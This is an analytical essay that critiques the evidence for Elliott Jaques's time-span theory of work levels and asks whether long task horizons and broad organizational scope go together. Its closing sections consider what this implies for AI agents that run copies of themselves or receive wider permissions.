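The pilot study by Worth and Brooks reports time spans instead of a correlation. The two officers watched Jaques conduct interviews, practiced on fellow students, and then interviewed commanders in the US Army and Coast Guard. They did not explain the hypothesis beforehand because they had found that doing so distracted people. The interviewer played a subordinate receiving a task and narrowed the deadline as Jaques did.

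| Command | Time span the theory expects | Range among all commanders | Range among current commanders | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brigade | Two to five years | One to five years | One to two years | Two years |
| Battalion | One to two years | One to five years | One to two years | One year |
| Company | Three months to one year | Three months to one year | Three months to one year | Three months |

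The most common answers are in the right order, and each is at the very bottom of its expected band. The ranges support the theory less, since brigade and battalion commands have the same range in both columns. The longest time spans came from former commanders, who had some trouble remembering details.

The company result also rests on a single duty. The clearest long task at that level was the quarterly management of a fund for self-service supplies, while the other tasks took two or three weeks. Without the fund, a company commander's time span would be under a month, which would put the commander in stratum 1 with shop-floor workers. But managing this fund is hardly what makes commanding a company more responsible than working in a factory. Worth and Brooks themselves observed that the longest tasks did not seem to weigh most heavily on commanders.

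### How far to trust the measurements

An analyst who misses the longest task gets the wrong time span. For a plant manager that Laner and colleagues discuss, the error is at least 70 percent. They point out that no one can check whether the list of tasks is complete, so the decision to stop looking rests almost entirely with the manager. They also question the rule that only current tasks count. If "current" means the tasks in progress today, the answer varies with the workload. If it means the usual tasks, the manager has to rely on memory, and the analyst has to decide how far back to go.

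A defender can reply that Jaques had good reason to choose the longest task. That doesn't make the task any easier to find.

Errors also arise when the analyst finds the right task. Laner and colleagues calculated that the rounding Jaques allowed amounts to about 20 percent in either direction. A role with a true time span of 22 months could be measured at anywhere from 18 to 26 months, which could place it in either stratum 3 or stratum 4. They found that equally competent analysts disagreed by more than this in practice, especially about roles in which the holder works on one task at a time. They knew of no analyst who would defend his own results for such roles with complete confidence. Analysts agreed much more about higher-level jobs, partly because the rounding there is coarser.

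These errors damage the correlations less than it may seem. In Gould's sample the longest time span was 36 times the shortest, and errors of 20 percent hardly change the order of roles over such a range. But within stratum 3 the longest possible span is only twice the shortest, so the same errors could be about as large as the real differences between roles. Random error also tends to weaken a correlation, so it can't explain why so many of the published ones are high.

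Expectations could partly explain it. In the interviews that Laner and colleagues describe, the analyst first teaches the manager what "task", "discretion" and "review" mean, then corrects how the manager uses them. The two draw up the list of tasks together. The Berkeley researchers came to realize that measurement begins with the first explanation, and that the manager does the measuring, not the analyst. They add that users of the method judge an analyst's skill partly by how well he gets managers to disregard other considerations, such as the importance or variety of the work. If either person expects a role of that rank to have a certain time span, that expectation can affect which tasks they accept and which deadlines they settle on.

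Gould's interviews were open to a similar influence because he asked subordinates what pay would be fair before he asked managers to commit themselves to deadlines. He could therefore have known the pay figures while he was pressing for the time spans. There is no sign that he steered anyone, but a second interviewer who knew neither the pay nor the rank would have removed the doubt.

John Evans, one of Jaques's associates, argued that accurate answers depend on managers accepting that describing their subordinates' tasks is part of the job they are accountable for. That would favor a consultant with authority from above over a visiting researcher. Laner and colleagues replied that he gave no evidence for this, and that fear of sanctions may not make people's answers more accurate. They saw grounds for preferring an independent researcher, whom managers usually helped willingly once they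 understood the concepts, though that often took a series of arguments.

Craddock contrasts researchers who spent years inside a firm with critics who never did. But companies and government agencies that let consultants in for years often keep the results to themselves, so outsiders are least able to check the studies that defenders value most. Gould mentions this secrecy as a continuing obstacle to gathering hard data.

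Many of the available accounts also promote the theory. In *Summary of Scientific Critiques of a General Theory of Managerial Hierarchy*, Ivanov cites correlations of 0.89 to 0.95 between time span and felt-fair pay and concludes that "All of these studies confirm Dr. Jaques' theory". His section on critiques consists almost entirely of supporting results. It includes a thesis on US presidential elections that, he says, confirmed that the more capable candidate always wins. He reports that the candidate in the higher stratum won five of the seven elections, and that both candidates were in the same stratum in the other two. The publisher of Richardson's book promises "dramatic evidence" from a scientifically controlled experiment but gives no figures in its description.

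Supporters also tend to explain failures in ways that protect the theory. In a 1984 thesis on 62 American school administrators, McGee found a correlation of only 0.31 between time span and felt-fair pay. Craddock thinks that McGee misunderstood the definition, misapplied the method, or found real organizational chaos, and probably all three. He has some reason to suspect a problem, because the time spans averaged about a year for superiors and subordinates alike. But if supporters always blame a weak correlation on the researcher or the organization, no result could count against Jaques's theory.

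Laner and colleagues at Berkeley had no stake in the theory, which makes their favorable conclusions more credible. They found the measurements only moderately precise and had no correlation of their own to report, but they still considered time span a valuable tool. They knew of no other way to place jobs at every level and in different organizations on a single scale of responsibility, and they thought time span had no serious competitor above the wage-earning level.

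### Within a single rank

Nearly all the high correlations come from samples that mix several ranks, and the relation is much weaker within a single rank. Cameron studied 185 British employees below managerial level in eight firms and found a correlation of 0.32 between time span and felt-fair pay. Theocarakis calculated a correlation of 0.38 in one of Krimpas's firms, where 44 of the 46 people were in stratum 1. Squaring the correlations gives the share of variation in felt-fair pay associated with time span, which is 10 percent for Cameron and 14 percent for Theocarakis, compared with 79 percent for the average correlation of 0.89 across ranks.

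Craddock accepts that these low figures are real. He suggests that Jaques overestimated how finely people can judge such things because he had spent 17 years with the same employees at Glacier, who had become used to his concepts and "may have compared notes". This helps reconcile the low figures with the theory. But if the employees did compare notes, their answers were not the independent judgments that made Jaques's original finding so striking.

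Other evidence from the lower ranks is similar. Milkovich and Campbell asked 167 keypunch operators, who typed data onto punched cards, what pay would be fair. They assumed, without measuring it, that all the operators had the same time span. Jaques had claimed that people at one level of work would agree to within 5 percent, but the standard deviation of the operators' answers was 12.8 percent of the average. Laner and colleagues also found, in graphs from Jaques's own collaborators, that felt-fair pay varied most at the lowest levels and less at the levels where staff were salaried. They regarded this as particularly damaging because agreement about fair pay was the main argument for the validity of time span.

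Part of the explanation is probably that time span is also hardest to measure here, and unreliable measurements weaken a correlation. The Berkeley researchers' simpler explanation was that wage earners want pay to reflect more than judgment.

Craddock's averages allow a rough check on how much rank accounts for the overall relation between time span and felt-fair pay. His average correlations are 0.87 between time span and rank, 0.915 between felt-fair pay and rank, and 0.89 between time span and felt-fair pay. If time span and felt-fair pay were related only because both rise with rank, their correlation should be 0.87 times 0.915, or about 0.80. The actual figure is slightly higher, and the standard formula for holding a third quantity constant gives a correlation of 0.47 among people of equal rank. This is only an illustration, because the three averages come from different samples and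 the 0.915 depends largely on experiments with college students. Still, 0.47 is much closer to the figures of Cameron and Theocarakis than to 0.89.

The same thing could happen with horizon and breadth. The table shows a hypothetical organization with three ranks and four roles in each. For each role, it lists how many months ahead the longest task is due and how many departments and outside organizations the role has to deal with.

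| Rank | First role | Second role | Third role | Fourth role |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 6 months, 4 contacts | 6 months, 8 contacts | 10 months, 4 contacts | 10 months, 8 contacts |
| Middle | 16 months, 14 contacts | 16 months, 18 contacts | 20 months, 14 contacts | 20 months, 18 contacts |
| Upper | 26 months, 24 contacts | 26 months, 28 contacts | 30 months, 24 contacts | 30 months, 28 contacts |

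Within each rank, the correlation between horizon and breadth is zero, because the longer roles have the same numbers of contacts as the shorter ones. Across all twelve roles, the average horizon is 18 months and the average breadth is 16 contacts. The products of each role's distances from these two averages add up to 800, and the squared distances add up to 848 for horizon and 848 for breadth. The correlation across all twelve roles is therefore 800/848, or 0.94, about as high as the best figures in the published studies.

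A straight line fitted to the twelve roles predicts that a role will gain almost four contacts if its horizon grows from 16 to 20 months. In the middle rank, however, the 20-month roles have no more contacts on average than the 16-month ones. Promotion in this organization brings both more contacts and longer tasks, but a longer task without a promotion brings no extra contacts. Real organizations may work differently, but a correlation across ranks can't distinguish an organization like this one from one in which longer tasks themselves require more contacts.

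### Studies that come close to measuring breadth

Rank could in principle stand in for breadth, since senior people usually seem to deal with more of the organization. How well this works depends on the correlation between rank and breadth. If that correlation is *b* and the correlation between time span and rank is *a*, the correlation between time span and breadth must lie between *ab* − √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)) and *ab* + √((1 − *a*²)(1 − *b*²)).

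Craddock's average correlation between time span and rank is 0.87. If the correlation between rank and breadth is also 0.87, the correlation between time span and breadth must be at least 0.51 and could be as high as 1. If the correlation between rank and breadth is 0.5, the correlation between time span and breadth could be anywhere from 0.01 to 0.86. So a strong correlation between time span and rank guarantees very little about breadth unless rank and breadth are also strongly correlated, and the main studies did not measure the correlation between rank and breadth.

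Pay is also a doubtful stand-in for time span because a high felt-fair pay could reflect a long horizon, a large staff or a high rank. Thomas Mahoney asked students and corporate compensation administrators about fair pay for different positions. According to Craddock, their answers correlated at 0.85 to 0.98 with the number of subordinates and at 0.88 to 0.94 with reporting level. People evidently consider headcount when they judge fair pay. Mahoney's studies did not include time span.

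A few researchers measured something closer to breadth. In a 1976 Berkeley thesis, Wirth studied 121 roles in three transportation companies, from first-line managers to chief executives, and reported an average correlation of 0.95 between time span and a measure of each role. Craddock notes that this measure added resources to hierarchy level, which Jaques regarded as a departure from the theory. Because the measure combines the two, the correlation doesn't show whether roles with longer time spans control more resources than other roles of the same rank.

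Kvålseth later devised a measure of job variety and applied it to 18 shop-floor and clerical roles in a steel firm. He related the measure to time-span analysis, but Craddock gives no correlation between the two and says they are not quite the same. Variety is also only loosely related to the kind of breadth found in Jaques's higher roles, since a clerk may do many different things in a day without dealing with anyone outside the office.

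In another thesis, from 1995, Mehltretter found a correlation of 0.85 between the size of a medical practice and the mental complexity of the physician who ran it. Size is a kind of breadth, but he compared it with a rating of the physician's capability, not with the length of the physician's tasks. The result therefore supports the pairing only if one accepts Jaques's belief that capability and time span go together.

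Craddock's tables contain little from after 2000. In 2002 Popovich reported a significant relation between time span and hierarchy level among 34 Argentine chief executives and chairmen. This sample comes from the top of the scale, where most studies have no participants, but Craddock gives no correlation for it. In 2003 Carraher presented results from 834 managers and entrepreneurs in six countries and correctly predicted who would be satisfied with their pay in more than 80 percent of cases. Neither study compared time span with breadth. Craddock's bibliography ends in 2014, and none of the studies in its tables reports a correlation between time span and the number of functions or outside parties a role deals with.

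The Army's interviews with generals came closer than most of these studies to testing the pairing, since they covered both time spans and relations outside the command, with results by rank. A direct test would compare generals of the same rank to see whether those with longer time spans also said more about other services, allies and the outside world. It would be better still to count the people and organizations each general actually had to deal with.

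## Roles in which horizon and breadth come apart

Until somebody makes that count, individual jobs can at least show whether horizon and breadth have to go together. A role is "broad" here if the person in it deals with many people, functions or outside parties, so abstract thinking alone does not count. A single narrow role with a distant goal would show that a long horizon doesn't require broad scope, and a single broad role with a near goal would show that broad scope doesn't require a long horizon. The table sorts some candidates.

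| | Narrow scope | Broad scope |
|---|---|---|
| Long horizon | Machine designer, research scientist, forester | Head of a subsidiary company |
| Short horizon | Maintenance operator | Brigade commander at war, electricity grid controller |

The maintenance operator and the head of a subsidiary fit the pairing of horizon with breadth. The other five jobs seem not to fit it, although several look like less clear-cut exceptions on closer inspection.

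### Long horizons with few dealings

The machine designer is a good counterexample because Jaques chose it himself. He put the work in stratum 4, which means a task of two to five years. Yet the passage that Worth and Brooks quote describes only how the designer thinks, with no mention of suppliers, customers or colleagues. In the chart they take from Jaques, stratum 4 also includes the heads of medium-sized businesses, with up to 2,500 employees, so a designer can have the same level of work as someone running a company.

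A real designer would not work entirely alone. The new machine had to be cheaper and more versatile than the old one, so the designer would need to find out what parts cost and what users wanted to make. But two or three colleagues could supply that information. If the mechanics proved harder than expected and the company allowed four years instead of two, the designer would spend the extra time thinking and would not need to involve anyone else.

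Whole research departments may combine long horizons with a narrow range of dealings. In a 1967 article, Paul Lawrence and Jay Lorsch compared the sales, production, and research and development departments of several companies. According to the podcast Talking About Organizations, each department had to meet the demands of a different part of the environment: the market for sales, technical and economic conditions for production, and science for research. Pendyala's slides, *Differentiation and integration in complex organizations*, include Lawrence and Lorsch's hypothesis that a department's time orientation depends on how long it waits for definitive feedback. A salesperson may know within weeks whether a customer will buy, and a production manager within a day whether a batch has passed inspection, but a researcher may wait years to learn whether an idea works.

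If this hypothesis is right, a long horizon can come from slow feedback and have nothing to do with breadth. Sales staff talk to customers all day and think about this quarter's orders, while researchers look years ahead and may seldom deal with anyone outside the laboratory. The hypothesis also resembles Jaques's original review point, since both depend on how long evidence of good or bad work takes to arrive. But time orientation describes people's outlook, and a researcher who thinks about the next decade may have an assignment due in a year. Gould rejected Goodman's negative result because Goodman had not measured time span itself, and supporters of the pairing could make the same objection here.

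Figures on how long innovation takes can also be mistaken for the time span of a single role. *Improving the Development, Acceptance, and Use of New Technology*, a National Academies publication, cites estimates by Quinn of 7 to 15 years from invention to financial success and 3 to 25 years from invention to commercial production. These figures cover the whole innovation, and a scientist may finish their part in the first two years. Engineers then have to develop the product, a factory has to make it, and sales staff have to find buyers. Anyone accountable for the whole fifteen years would have to deal with all of these groups, so that role would be both long and broad.

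Delays complicate the figures further. The same publication warns that hoped-for timetables may prove unrealistic, and Jaques counted only the targeted time.

Promotion in a laboratory can greatly change the breadth of a scientist's work. *Research and Development*, a study of corporate laboratories, describes scientists who stop doing research once they become managers. They choose projects, hire people, obtain equipment, plan budgets and link the scientists with top management. A first-level manager has five to ten scientists, and managers at the next two levels have about 25 and 50. These broader duties don't necessarily bring a longer time span. If each of ten scientists has a three-year project, their manager may have nothing to deliver that takes longer than three years. Jaques would probably consider this a badly designed job, because he thought a manager should work one stratum above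 the people who report to them, but a company can ignore that recommendation.

The forester's horizon is longer still. Suppose a forester on a private estate plants oaks that nobody will fell for a hundred years. The forester may deal with only the owner, a nursery and a small planting crew. The owner might ask for a well-established plantation in five years and judge the forester's work then. Jaques's rule would give this role a time span of five years rather than a hundred, so the job is less extreme by his measure than it first appears.

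Even so, a time span of five years would put the forester at the same level as the *Handbook*'s plant manager, who deals with far more people. If the same oaks stood on public land, the forester might have to satisfy walkers, neighbors, conservation agencies and timber buyers. The trees would take just as long to grow, so the breadth of the job would depend on who owned the land and who had a say in its use.

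### Broad dealings with near deadlines

Jaques told the two officers that his time spans applied to peacetime and that war, which moves faster, compresses them. Worth and Brooks give no figure for this compression, and they did not measure anyone in combat. But they thought they saw it in commanders training for a war that might begin within hours or weeks. The closer a task came to combat, the more its time span shrank. These commanders had long deadlines for construction and managing funds, and short ones for anything that prepared the unit to fight.

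Even tasks with near deadlines in these units depended on many other parties. To get tank crews qualified in gunnery, a commander needed others to provide range time, ammunition and fuel. The Department of the Army set rigid maintenance standards for the tanks. Crews also needed time to train together, and frequent personnel changes made that difficult. Commanders said that their superiors gave them as much latitude as possible, but that constraints like these determined much of what the unit did. The commanders believed they had shorter time spans than their superiors thought they had given them.

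A brigade doesn't shrink when a war begins, and its commander may have more to deal with, including neighboring units, air support, supply convoys and civilians in the way of the fighting. Suppose, for illustration, that war divides every time span by 50. The table applies this to the most common answers in Worth and Brooks's interviews.

| Command | Peacetime time span | Time span divided by 50 |
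|---|---|---|
| Company | 3 months | About 2 days |
| Battalion | 1 year | About 1 week |
| Brigade | 2 years | About 2 weeks |

The three commands are in the same order in both columns, so a study of an army at war could find the same high correlation between time span and rank as a study of an army at peace. But the wartime brigade commander has a shorter time span than a peacetime company captain. An analyst who knew only the two-week figure would put the brigade commander in stratum 1, with shop-floor workers. Task length may therefore indicate breadth within one setting but mislead across settings that move at different speeds.

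Laner and colleagues mention a theoretical model that helps to explain the compression. In it, an organization is a set of nested control loops. In each loop, a superior allocates work, compares the results with what was expected, and corrects the difference. The delay in a loop is related to the time span at that level. In war, a mistake does serious damage sooner, so every loop needs a shorter delay, but not necessarily fewer people.

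Electricity grid controllers have short deadlines and deal with many outside parties. They keep the supply of power equal to demand from moment to moment by instructing power stations and coordinating with neighboring grids and local distributors. Many of these stations, grids and distributors belong to other companies. If a controller's longest task is to carry out the day's plan, the targeted completion rule gives the role a time span of one day.

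The older idea of a review point would give a grid controller a time span longer than one day. A controller might keep slightly too much expensive reserve power running, and a manager might not notice for months. Jaques reasoned this way when he gave air traffic controllers a time span of six months. But even six months belongs in stratum 2, the band of a first-line manager, and many first-line managers deal mostly with their own staff. The grid controller still has broad scope and a fairly short horizon, although the contrast is less striking than the one-day figure suggests.

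### The plant manager's two kinds of work

The plant manager role in the *Time-Span Handbook* is hard to place in the two-by-two table. The role's five-year time span comes from occasional projects such as plant extensions, while the main job of running the plant has no task longer than about eighteen months. It is unclear whether the long projects or the daily running of the plant makes the role broad.

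Neither Jaques nor the Berkeley researchers counted the people involved in each kind of work, but a rough list is possible. To run the plant, the manager has to deal with the whole workforce, and probably with maintenance, the sales department's orders, late deliveries, the union and safety inspectors. Extending the plant requires architects, builders, equipment makers, money from head office and permission from the local authority. These long projects can be broad too, and some of the outsiders they involve have little to do with the plant from day to day.

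Suppose the company splits the job and gives all the long projects to a development engineer with three assistants. The plant manager's time span falls from five years to eighteen months, which is in stratum 3, but the manager still runs the whole workforce. The engineer now has the five-year time span and deals with many of the outside parties. Whether the breadth of the original role moves with the long tasks therefore depends on whether breadth is measured by headcount or by outside parties.

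A role's time span is the length of its longest task, whereas its breadth accumulates over all of its tasks. A manager might have twenty month-long tasks, each with a different department, and one five-year plan to write alone. That role would be long and broad, although no task in it was both. So even a perfect correlation between the time span and breadth of roles would not show that longer tasks involve more people than shorter ones.

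A researcher would have to watch managers at work to find out which tasks give their roles breadth. Mintzberg did this in *Structured Observation as a Method to Study Managerial Work* (1970), spending a week each with the chief executives of a consulting firm, a hospital, a consumer goods manufacturer, a school system and a technology company. He later drew on the study for his book *The Nature of Managerial Work* (1973). Forty-nine percent of the executives' activities lasted less than nine minutes, and only 10 percent lasted more than an hour. Telephone calls averaged six minutes. Calls, meetings and tours of the premises filled 78 percent of the 202 hours he recorded. *Mintzberg was Right!*, a later study of four top managers, replicated his results in all important dimensions.

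Mintzberg illustrates his method with a composite of a typical executive morning. The executive arrives at 8:20 and hears from the manufacturing manager about a fire that did $30,000 of damage. By lunchtime the executive has warned the chairman about trouble at a coming meeting, given a plaque to a retiring employee, and heard the treasurer's side of a quarrel with the Antwerp office. The executive has also walked through the plant, set the limits of a multimillion-dollar negotiation in a call, and argued with consultants over their fees. Mintzberg lists ten contacts, and only the meeting with the consultants lasts longer than half an hour.

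A short activity can be part of a long task. An executive may spend a few minutes on a call about a deal that takes months to conclude, and a nine-minute conversation could be one of hundreds of steps in a five-year project. Mintzberg's findings therefore show only that chief executives deal with other people in short episodes, not that their horizons are short.

Mintzberg's records also don't show whether long or short tasks led to most of those contacts. For each contact, he recorded the purpose, the participants, who started it, how long it lasted and where it took place, but not when the task behind it was due. A researcher who repeated the study and also recorded that date could sort the contacts by deadline and see which tasks involved the most people. The count would be rough because some contacts would serve several tasks, but it would be better than guessing from job descriptions.

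### Complexity and outside reach

Jaques's theory can accommodate the designer and the scientist because it defines a higher level of work as more complex work, whether or not it involves managing anyone. A designer with a four-year task and no staff is therefore an ordinary case of stratum 4 work.

This is a good defense of the theory, but it weakens the argument from long horizons to broad scope. Complexity depends on how many parts of a problem affect one another and so can't be dealt with separately. Outside reach is the range of people and organizations a person must consult, persuade or act on. A designer whose machine has 40 parts, any two of which might interfere, has 780 pairs to consider but may need to talk to only two colleagues. A clerk who sends the same payment reminder to 500 customers has 500 outside parties, but the task has few parts that affect one another.

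Anyone who wants to use Jaques's theory to predict how much a role involves outside parties needs to show that longer tasks are more complex and that more complex tasks involve more outside parties. The theory includes only the first claim. The link between complexity and outside parties depends on the kind of problem. It is strong when the difficulty comes from other people's conflicting wishes, as it does for generals who must get allied governments to agree, but it can be absent when the difficulty is mechanical or mathematical.

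Even the link between length and complexity is open to dispute. According to Laner and colleagues, most people who had studied the technique had reservations about using time alone. They thought that a position's salary and status also depended on things that time might not capture, including the importance and complexity of its decisions and the variety of its responsibilities.

The wartime commander makes this problem hard to avoid. If commanding a brigade is as complex in war as in peace, the shorter time span in war no longer measures its complexity. If complexity does fall with time span, then a brigade in battle with a two-week time span is simpler to command than a peacetime company whose longest task is the quarterly management of a supply fund, which few people would believe. Jaques could keep the ranks in order by using a separate scale for war, with much shorter bands for the same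 strata. But he would need some way to compare complexity other than time to decide which wartime band corresponds to which peacetime one.

We cannot tell from these examples how common the exceptions are. Long horizons could still go with broad scope in most jobs if organizations have few roles like the designer's and many like the subsidiary head's.

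## Why long horizons and broad scope go together in human work

Long horizons and broad scope may go together in most jobs, but whether they would for an AI agent depends on the cause. If tasks involve more people and outside events because they take longer, an agent with a longer task should have to deal with more of them too. But if companies just give their longest projects to people who already run large departments, a longer task need not involve more people or events for an agent.

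Long horizons and broad scope may go together for at least five reasons, and several could apply in the same company. Three invented jobs at a manufacturer help distinguish them. A mechanic has two weeks to repair a press, an engineer has two years to design a new kind of press, and a project leader has two years to open a plant. The figures in the table are based on the assumption that a full-time employee works 35 hours a week for 50 weeks a year.

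| Job | Deadline | Work required | Staff needed to meet the deadline | Outside parties at the start |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Two weeks | 70 hours | 1 | 1 (a parts supplier) |
| Machine design | Two years | 3,500 hours | 1 | 2 (a steel supplier and a customer) |
| Plant opening | Two years | 175,000 hours | 50 | 10 (builders, planners, a power company and others) |

The design takes fifty times as much working time as the repair but involves only one more outside party. The plant opening involves far more people than the design even though it takes exactly as long, so something other than length must explain that difference.

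### More time for things to change

The longer a task runs, the more likely something around it will change before it ends. While the plant is going up, a supplier may go bankrupt, the government may tighten a safety rule, or neighbors may object to the trucks. Each event gives the project leader somebody new to deal with. This is the exposure explanation, and it resembles Gould's point that longer tasks bring more obstacles. But Gould's obstacles could also be part of the problem itself, such as an awkward piece of geometry that delays the press designer without bringing anyone else into the work.

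Suppose that twenty parties besides the ten involved from the start might come to matter to the plant opening, and that each has a 5 percent chance of doing so in any month. After *t* months, the average number that have come to matter is 20 × (1 − 0.95^*t*).

| Time elapsed | Average number of the twenty who have come to matter |
|---|---|
| Two weeks | 0.5 |
| One year | 9.2 |
| Two years | 14.2 |
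| Five years | 19.1 |
| Ten years | 20.0 |

Longer tasks do become broader here because of their length, but each added year broadens them less, because fewer of the twenty parties are left to involve. The number of parties involved roughly doubles between one year and ten, while Jaques's maximum headcount grows from 50 to 20,000. Exposure could produce growth that steep only if new parties kept appearing at an increasing rate, and even then it would explain outside dealings better than the number of staff.

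For a longer task to need wider scope, its surroundings also have to change in ways that affect the result. *Role Complexity and Task Complexity* summarizes Jaques's theory, in which a task's complexity lies in the number, variety, rate of change and interweaving of its variables. Rate of change is a separate item in that list, and a task can last for years while its variables hardly change. The mechanics of a press, for example, will be the same in two years. Steel prices will change, but the designer can ignore them if the company only wants to know whether the new press works. If the 5 percent in the calculation is replaced with zero, the answer is zero after ten years as well as after two weeks.

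Even when changes matter, someone other than the person with the long task may deal with them. The company could freeze the specification of the press for two years and ask a sales manager to watch competitors, in which case the designer would not be exposed to the market even though the company would be.

An AI agent's exposure depends on how much time passes, not on how much work the agent does. An agent that ran the plant opening for two years would face the same bankruptcies and objections as a human leader. But an agent that finished the press design in a week would have only a week's exposure, even though the job would take an engineer two years.

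### Too much work for one person

The plant opening takes 175,000 hours of work, which one person would need 100 years to do. The project leader therefore has to direct other people, and anyone who takes on a project of that size will have a broad job.

The amount of work makes this job broad, not the time allowed for it. The number of staff needed is the total hours of work divided by the hours one person can work before the deadline. The company would need 100 people to open the plant in one year, 50 to open it in two, and 20 to open it in five. Long projects can still have large staffs because companies tend to give a bigger job both more people and more time. A project with eight times the work might get four times the staff and twice the time.

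AI agents could change this a lot, because an agent may be able to run copies of itself instead of hiring anyone. Ide and Talamàs (2023) build an economic model of this possibility in *Artificial Intelligence in the Knowledge Economy*. In it, a single AI system has a fixed level of knowledge, and firms can run as many copies as the available computing power allows. They cite a 2024 estimate by Dario Amodei, head of the AI company Anthropic, that AI models work 10 to 100 times as fast as people.

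If 100,000 of the plant's 175,000 hours are desk work (drawings, schedules, budgets and letters), twenty copies, each ten times as fast as a person, would finish it in 500 hours, or about three weeks of running day and night. This assumes the work divides perfectly, which it wouldn't. Two copies might order the same crane or make incompatible changes to a drawing, so a person or another copy would still have to coordinate them. But nobody would have to recruit the copies, pay them or win them over from another department.

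The agent would need computing power instead of staff. If its developer had already supplied enough, a bigger job would not have to involve anyone new. If not, the agent would have to ask for more, so a bigger job would again require it to deal with someone outside.

Copies also can't replace everyone on the project. The other 75,000 hours are physical work, which people or robots must do. The company needs consent from the planning authority, land from the landowner and a grid connection from the power company. These aren't labor, so copies of an agent can't supply them. If the labor explanation is right, a machine leading a large job will therefore need fewer staff than a human leader would, but about as many permissions.

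### Waiting for other people

The plant opening may take two years because so many people are involved in it. Suppose the company could build and equip the plant in 14 months if nobody had to wait for a decision. It waits four months for planning consent before the builders can start, three for a power connection, and three for a safety inspection at the end. Waiting for outside parties adds ten months, which brings the total to 24. In this case breadth causes length, the reverse of what exposure would suggest.

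A careful planner will also leave some slack. If ten parties each have a 90 percent chance of delivering on time, and their delays are independent, the chance that all ten do so is 35 percent. If the manager builds slack into the deadline, the role's time span gets longer.

Resources can lengthen a task in the same way. A military program that costs $10 billion takes ten years if it receives only $1 billion a year. A two-week repair takes three weeks if the only spare part has to come from abroad.

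A longer deadline would not make the press designer's job broader, because it would not add any approvals to wait for. Length and breadth would still be correlated, but using that correlation to predict the effect of a longer deadline would reverse cause and effect.

The same error is possible with AI agents. An agent that needs twelve people to approve its work will take a long time to finish, even if its own part takes minutes. Another agent may work for weeks on a proof without contacting anyone. Under this explanation, knowing that a task is broad helps predict that it will be long, but we can't tell from its length alone whether the time will be spent waiting or working.

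### Giving both to the same people

Jaques thought that people differ in how far ahead they can manage their own work. Gould describes this working capacity as the ability to pursue goals at work, which depends on how far ahead a person can manage. Unlike intelligence as IQ tests measure it, working capacity is supposed to come in distinct steps, and people at different steps organize and picture their work differently.

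The strategy+business profile presents the capacity as largely inborn. By about age 18, one person may be ready for tasks of three months and another for tasks of a year or more. Everyone continues to mature, with a noticeable leap about every 15 years. The profile calls the personal capacity a "time horizon" and uses "time span" only for jobs. *Time Span of Discretion*, by the technology forecaster Saffo (2011), uses one phrase for both, which blurs a distinction that Jaques's defenders relied on when they rejected Goodman's results.

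Jaques recommended matching a job's time span to the worker's. In Saffo's summary, workers whose jobs exceed their natural span will fail, and those whose jobs fall short of it will be unhappy. In *Time for the organization*, a master's thesis on Jaques's framework, the reasoning is that the complexity of intentional behavior rises with a task's expected completion time, so an organization can fit a person's capability for complexity to a role.

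A company that follows this advice will itself cause long horizons and broad scope to go together. It will give the people it considers most capable both its longest projects and its largest departments, since these belong to high strata. United Stationers, one of Jaques's clients, had what it called talent pool control rooms. According to strategy+business, tags on the wall identified 30-year-olds with stratum 4 capability, whom the company could prepare to be stratum 6 leaders by the time they were 60. Such a plan would give them longer projects and larger departments at the same time.

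Less systematic managers do something similar. Laner and colleagues found that managers tended to change the level of work in a role to suit what they thought its holder could do. The researchers raised this as a problem for measurement, because the level kept changing. It also means that selection can continue after an appointment, as when a manager who has done well gets a longer project and a second department in the same year.

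Critics have called Jaques's system rigid, mechanistic and even fascist, and Saffo recalls that some compared it to Huxley's *Brave New World*. But selection could produce the link between long horizons and broad scope even if Jaques was entirely wrong about inborn capacity. This only requires companies to act on their opinions of people, which could be based on seniority or charm.

Suppose the manufacturer gives the press design to its chief engineer, who runs a department of 40 and deals with 15 suppliers. It gives the plant opening to an operations director who already runs three plants, and the repair to an ordinary mechanic. A survey of these roles would show long horizons with broad scope and a short horizon with narrow scope. But the design itself involves only two outside parties. The chief engineer's other dealings come from running the department and would continue if the company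 canceled the design.

AI developers and users could similarly give the models they trust most both the longest tasks and the widest permissions. Across models, longer tasks would then go with wider permissions. But if one model had the same permissions for a one-hour task and a one-month task, selecting models by trust would be no reason to expect it to deal with more people during the longer task.

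### Hierarchies that nest goals and pass problems upward

The leader of the plant opening will divide the work among managers. One might get 14 months to put up the building, another six months to hire the workforce, and a third four months to install the presses. No part can finish after the whole does, and each involves fewer parties. The leader's task is longer and broader than any of these parts simply because of how the leader divided it.

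Jaques's followers recommend this kind of nesting. In *Readings in Global Organization Design*, each higher layer must be able to solve problems that the layer below cannot, and must set work and goals that the layer below can accomplish. The resulting pattern is between a leader and the people under that leader. It implies nothing about the press designer, who has an equally long task in a different part of the company.

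A reorganization of the police in Oakland, California, shows how much the breadth of a job can depend on such arrangements. One of Jaques's associates was the consultant. As strategy+business reports, the department made lieutenants in part of the city accountable for all policing in a small neighborhood around the clock, instead of for one eight-hour shift. Their captain said they now knew which residents wanted help with blight on a street corner or with drug dealers, which used to be his job to know. Clearing up a street corner takes longer than a night shift, so the change probably lengthened the lieutenants' tasks as well as broadening them.

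Economists have a separate account of why hard problems move upward. Garicano (2000), in *Hierarchies and the organization of knowledge in production*, starts from the difficulty of matching a problem with somebody who knows how to solve it. If everyone could see at once what kind of problem they had, each problem could go straight to the right expert. Since they can't, it makes sense for production workers to learn to solve the common or easy problems and pass the rest to specialized problem solvers, who then spend no time on routine work. Alfred Sloan, who ran General Motors, said of his own job in 1924, "I work fairly hard, but on exceptions."

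Ide and Talamàs use a simple version with two layers. Suppose mechanics solve a share *z* of the breakdowns they meet and pass the rest to an engineer. Each request takes the engineer a fraction *h* of the time a mechanic spends on one breakdown, whether or not the engineer knows the answer. The engineer can then support *n* = 1/(*h*(1 − *z*)) mechanics. If the mechanics solve 80 percent of breakdowns and *h* is one-tenth, *n* is 50. In the time each mechanic spends on one breakdown, the engineer gets ten requests, which fill that time.

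This arrangement gets more repairs done. If the engineer could solve 95 percent of all breakdowns, the team of 51 would fix 47.5 out of every 50. If all 51 worked separately for the same length of time, they would fix only about 41. Garicano (2015), in *Knowledge-based hierarchies*, reports that early empirical research had confirmed many of the more important implications of this line of theory.

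The engineer's job is broad because it covers the problems of 50 mechanics. But the formula doesn't include deadlines, so an engineer who spends the whole day answering twenty-minute questions also fits it. To get from Garicano's model to Jaques's pairing of long horizons with broad scope, we have to assume that the hardest problems also take the longest to show results. That may be true of deciding where to put a new plant, but not of fixing most broken presses.

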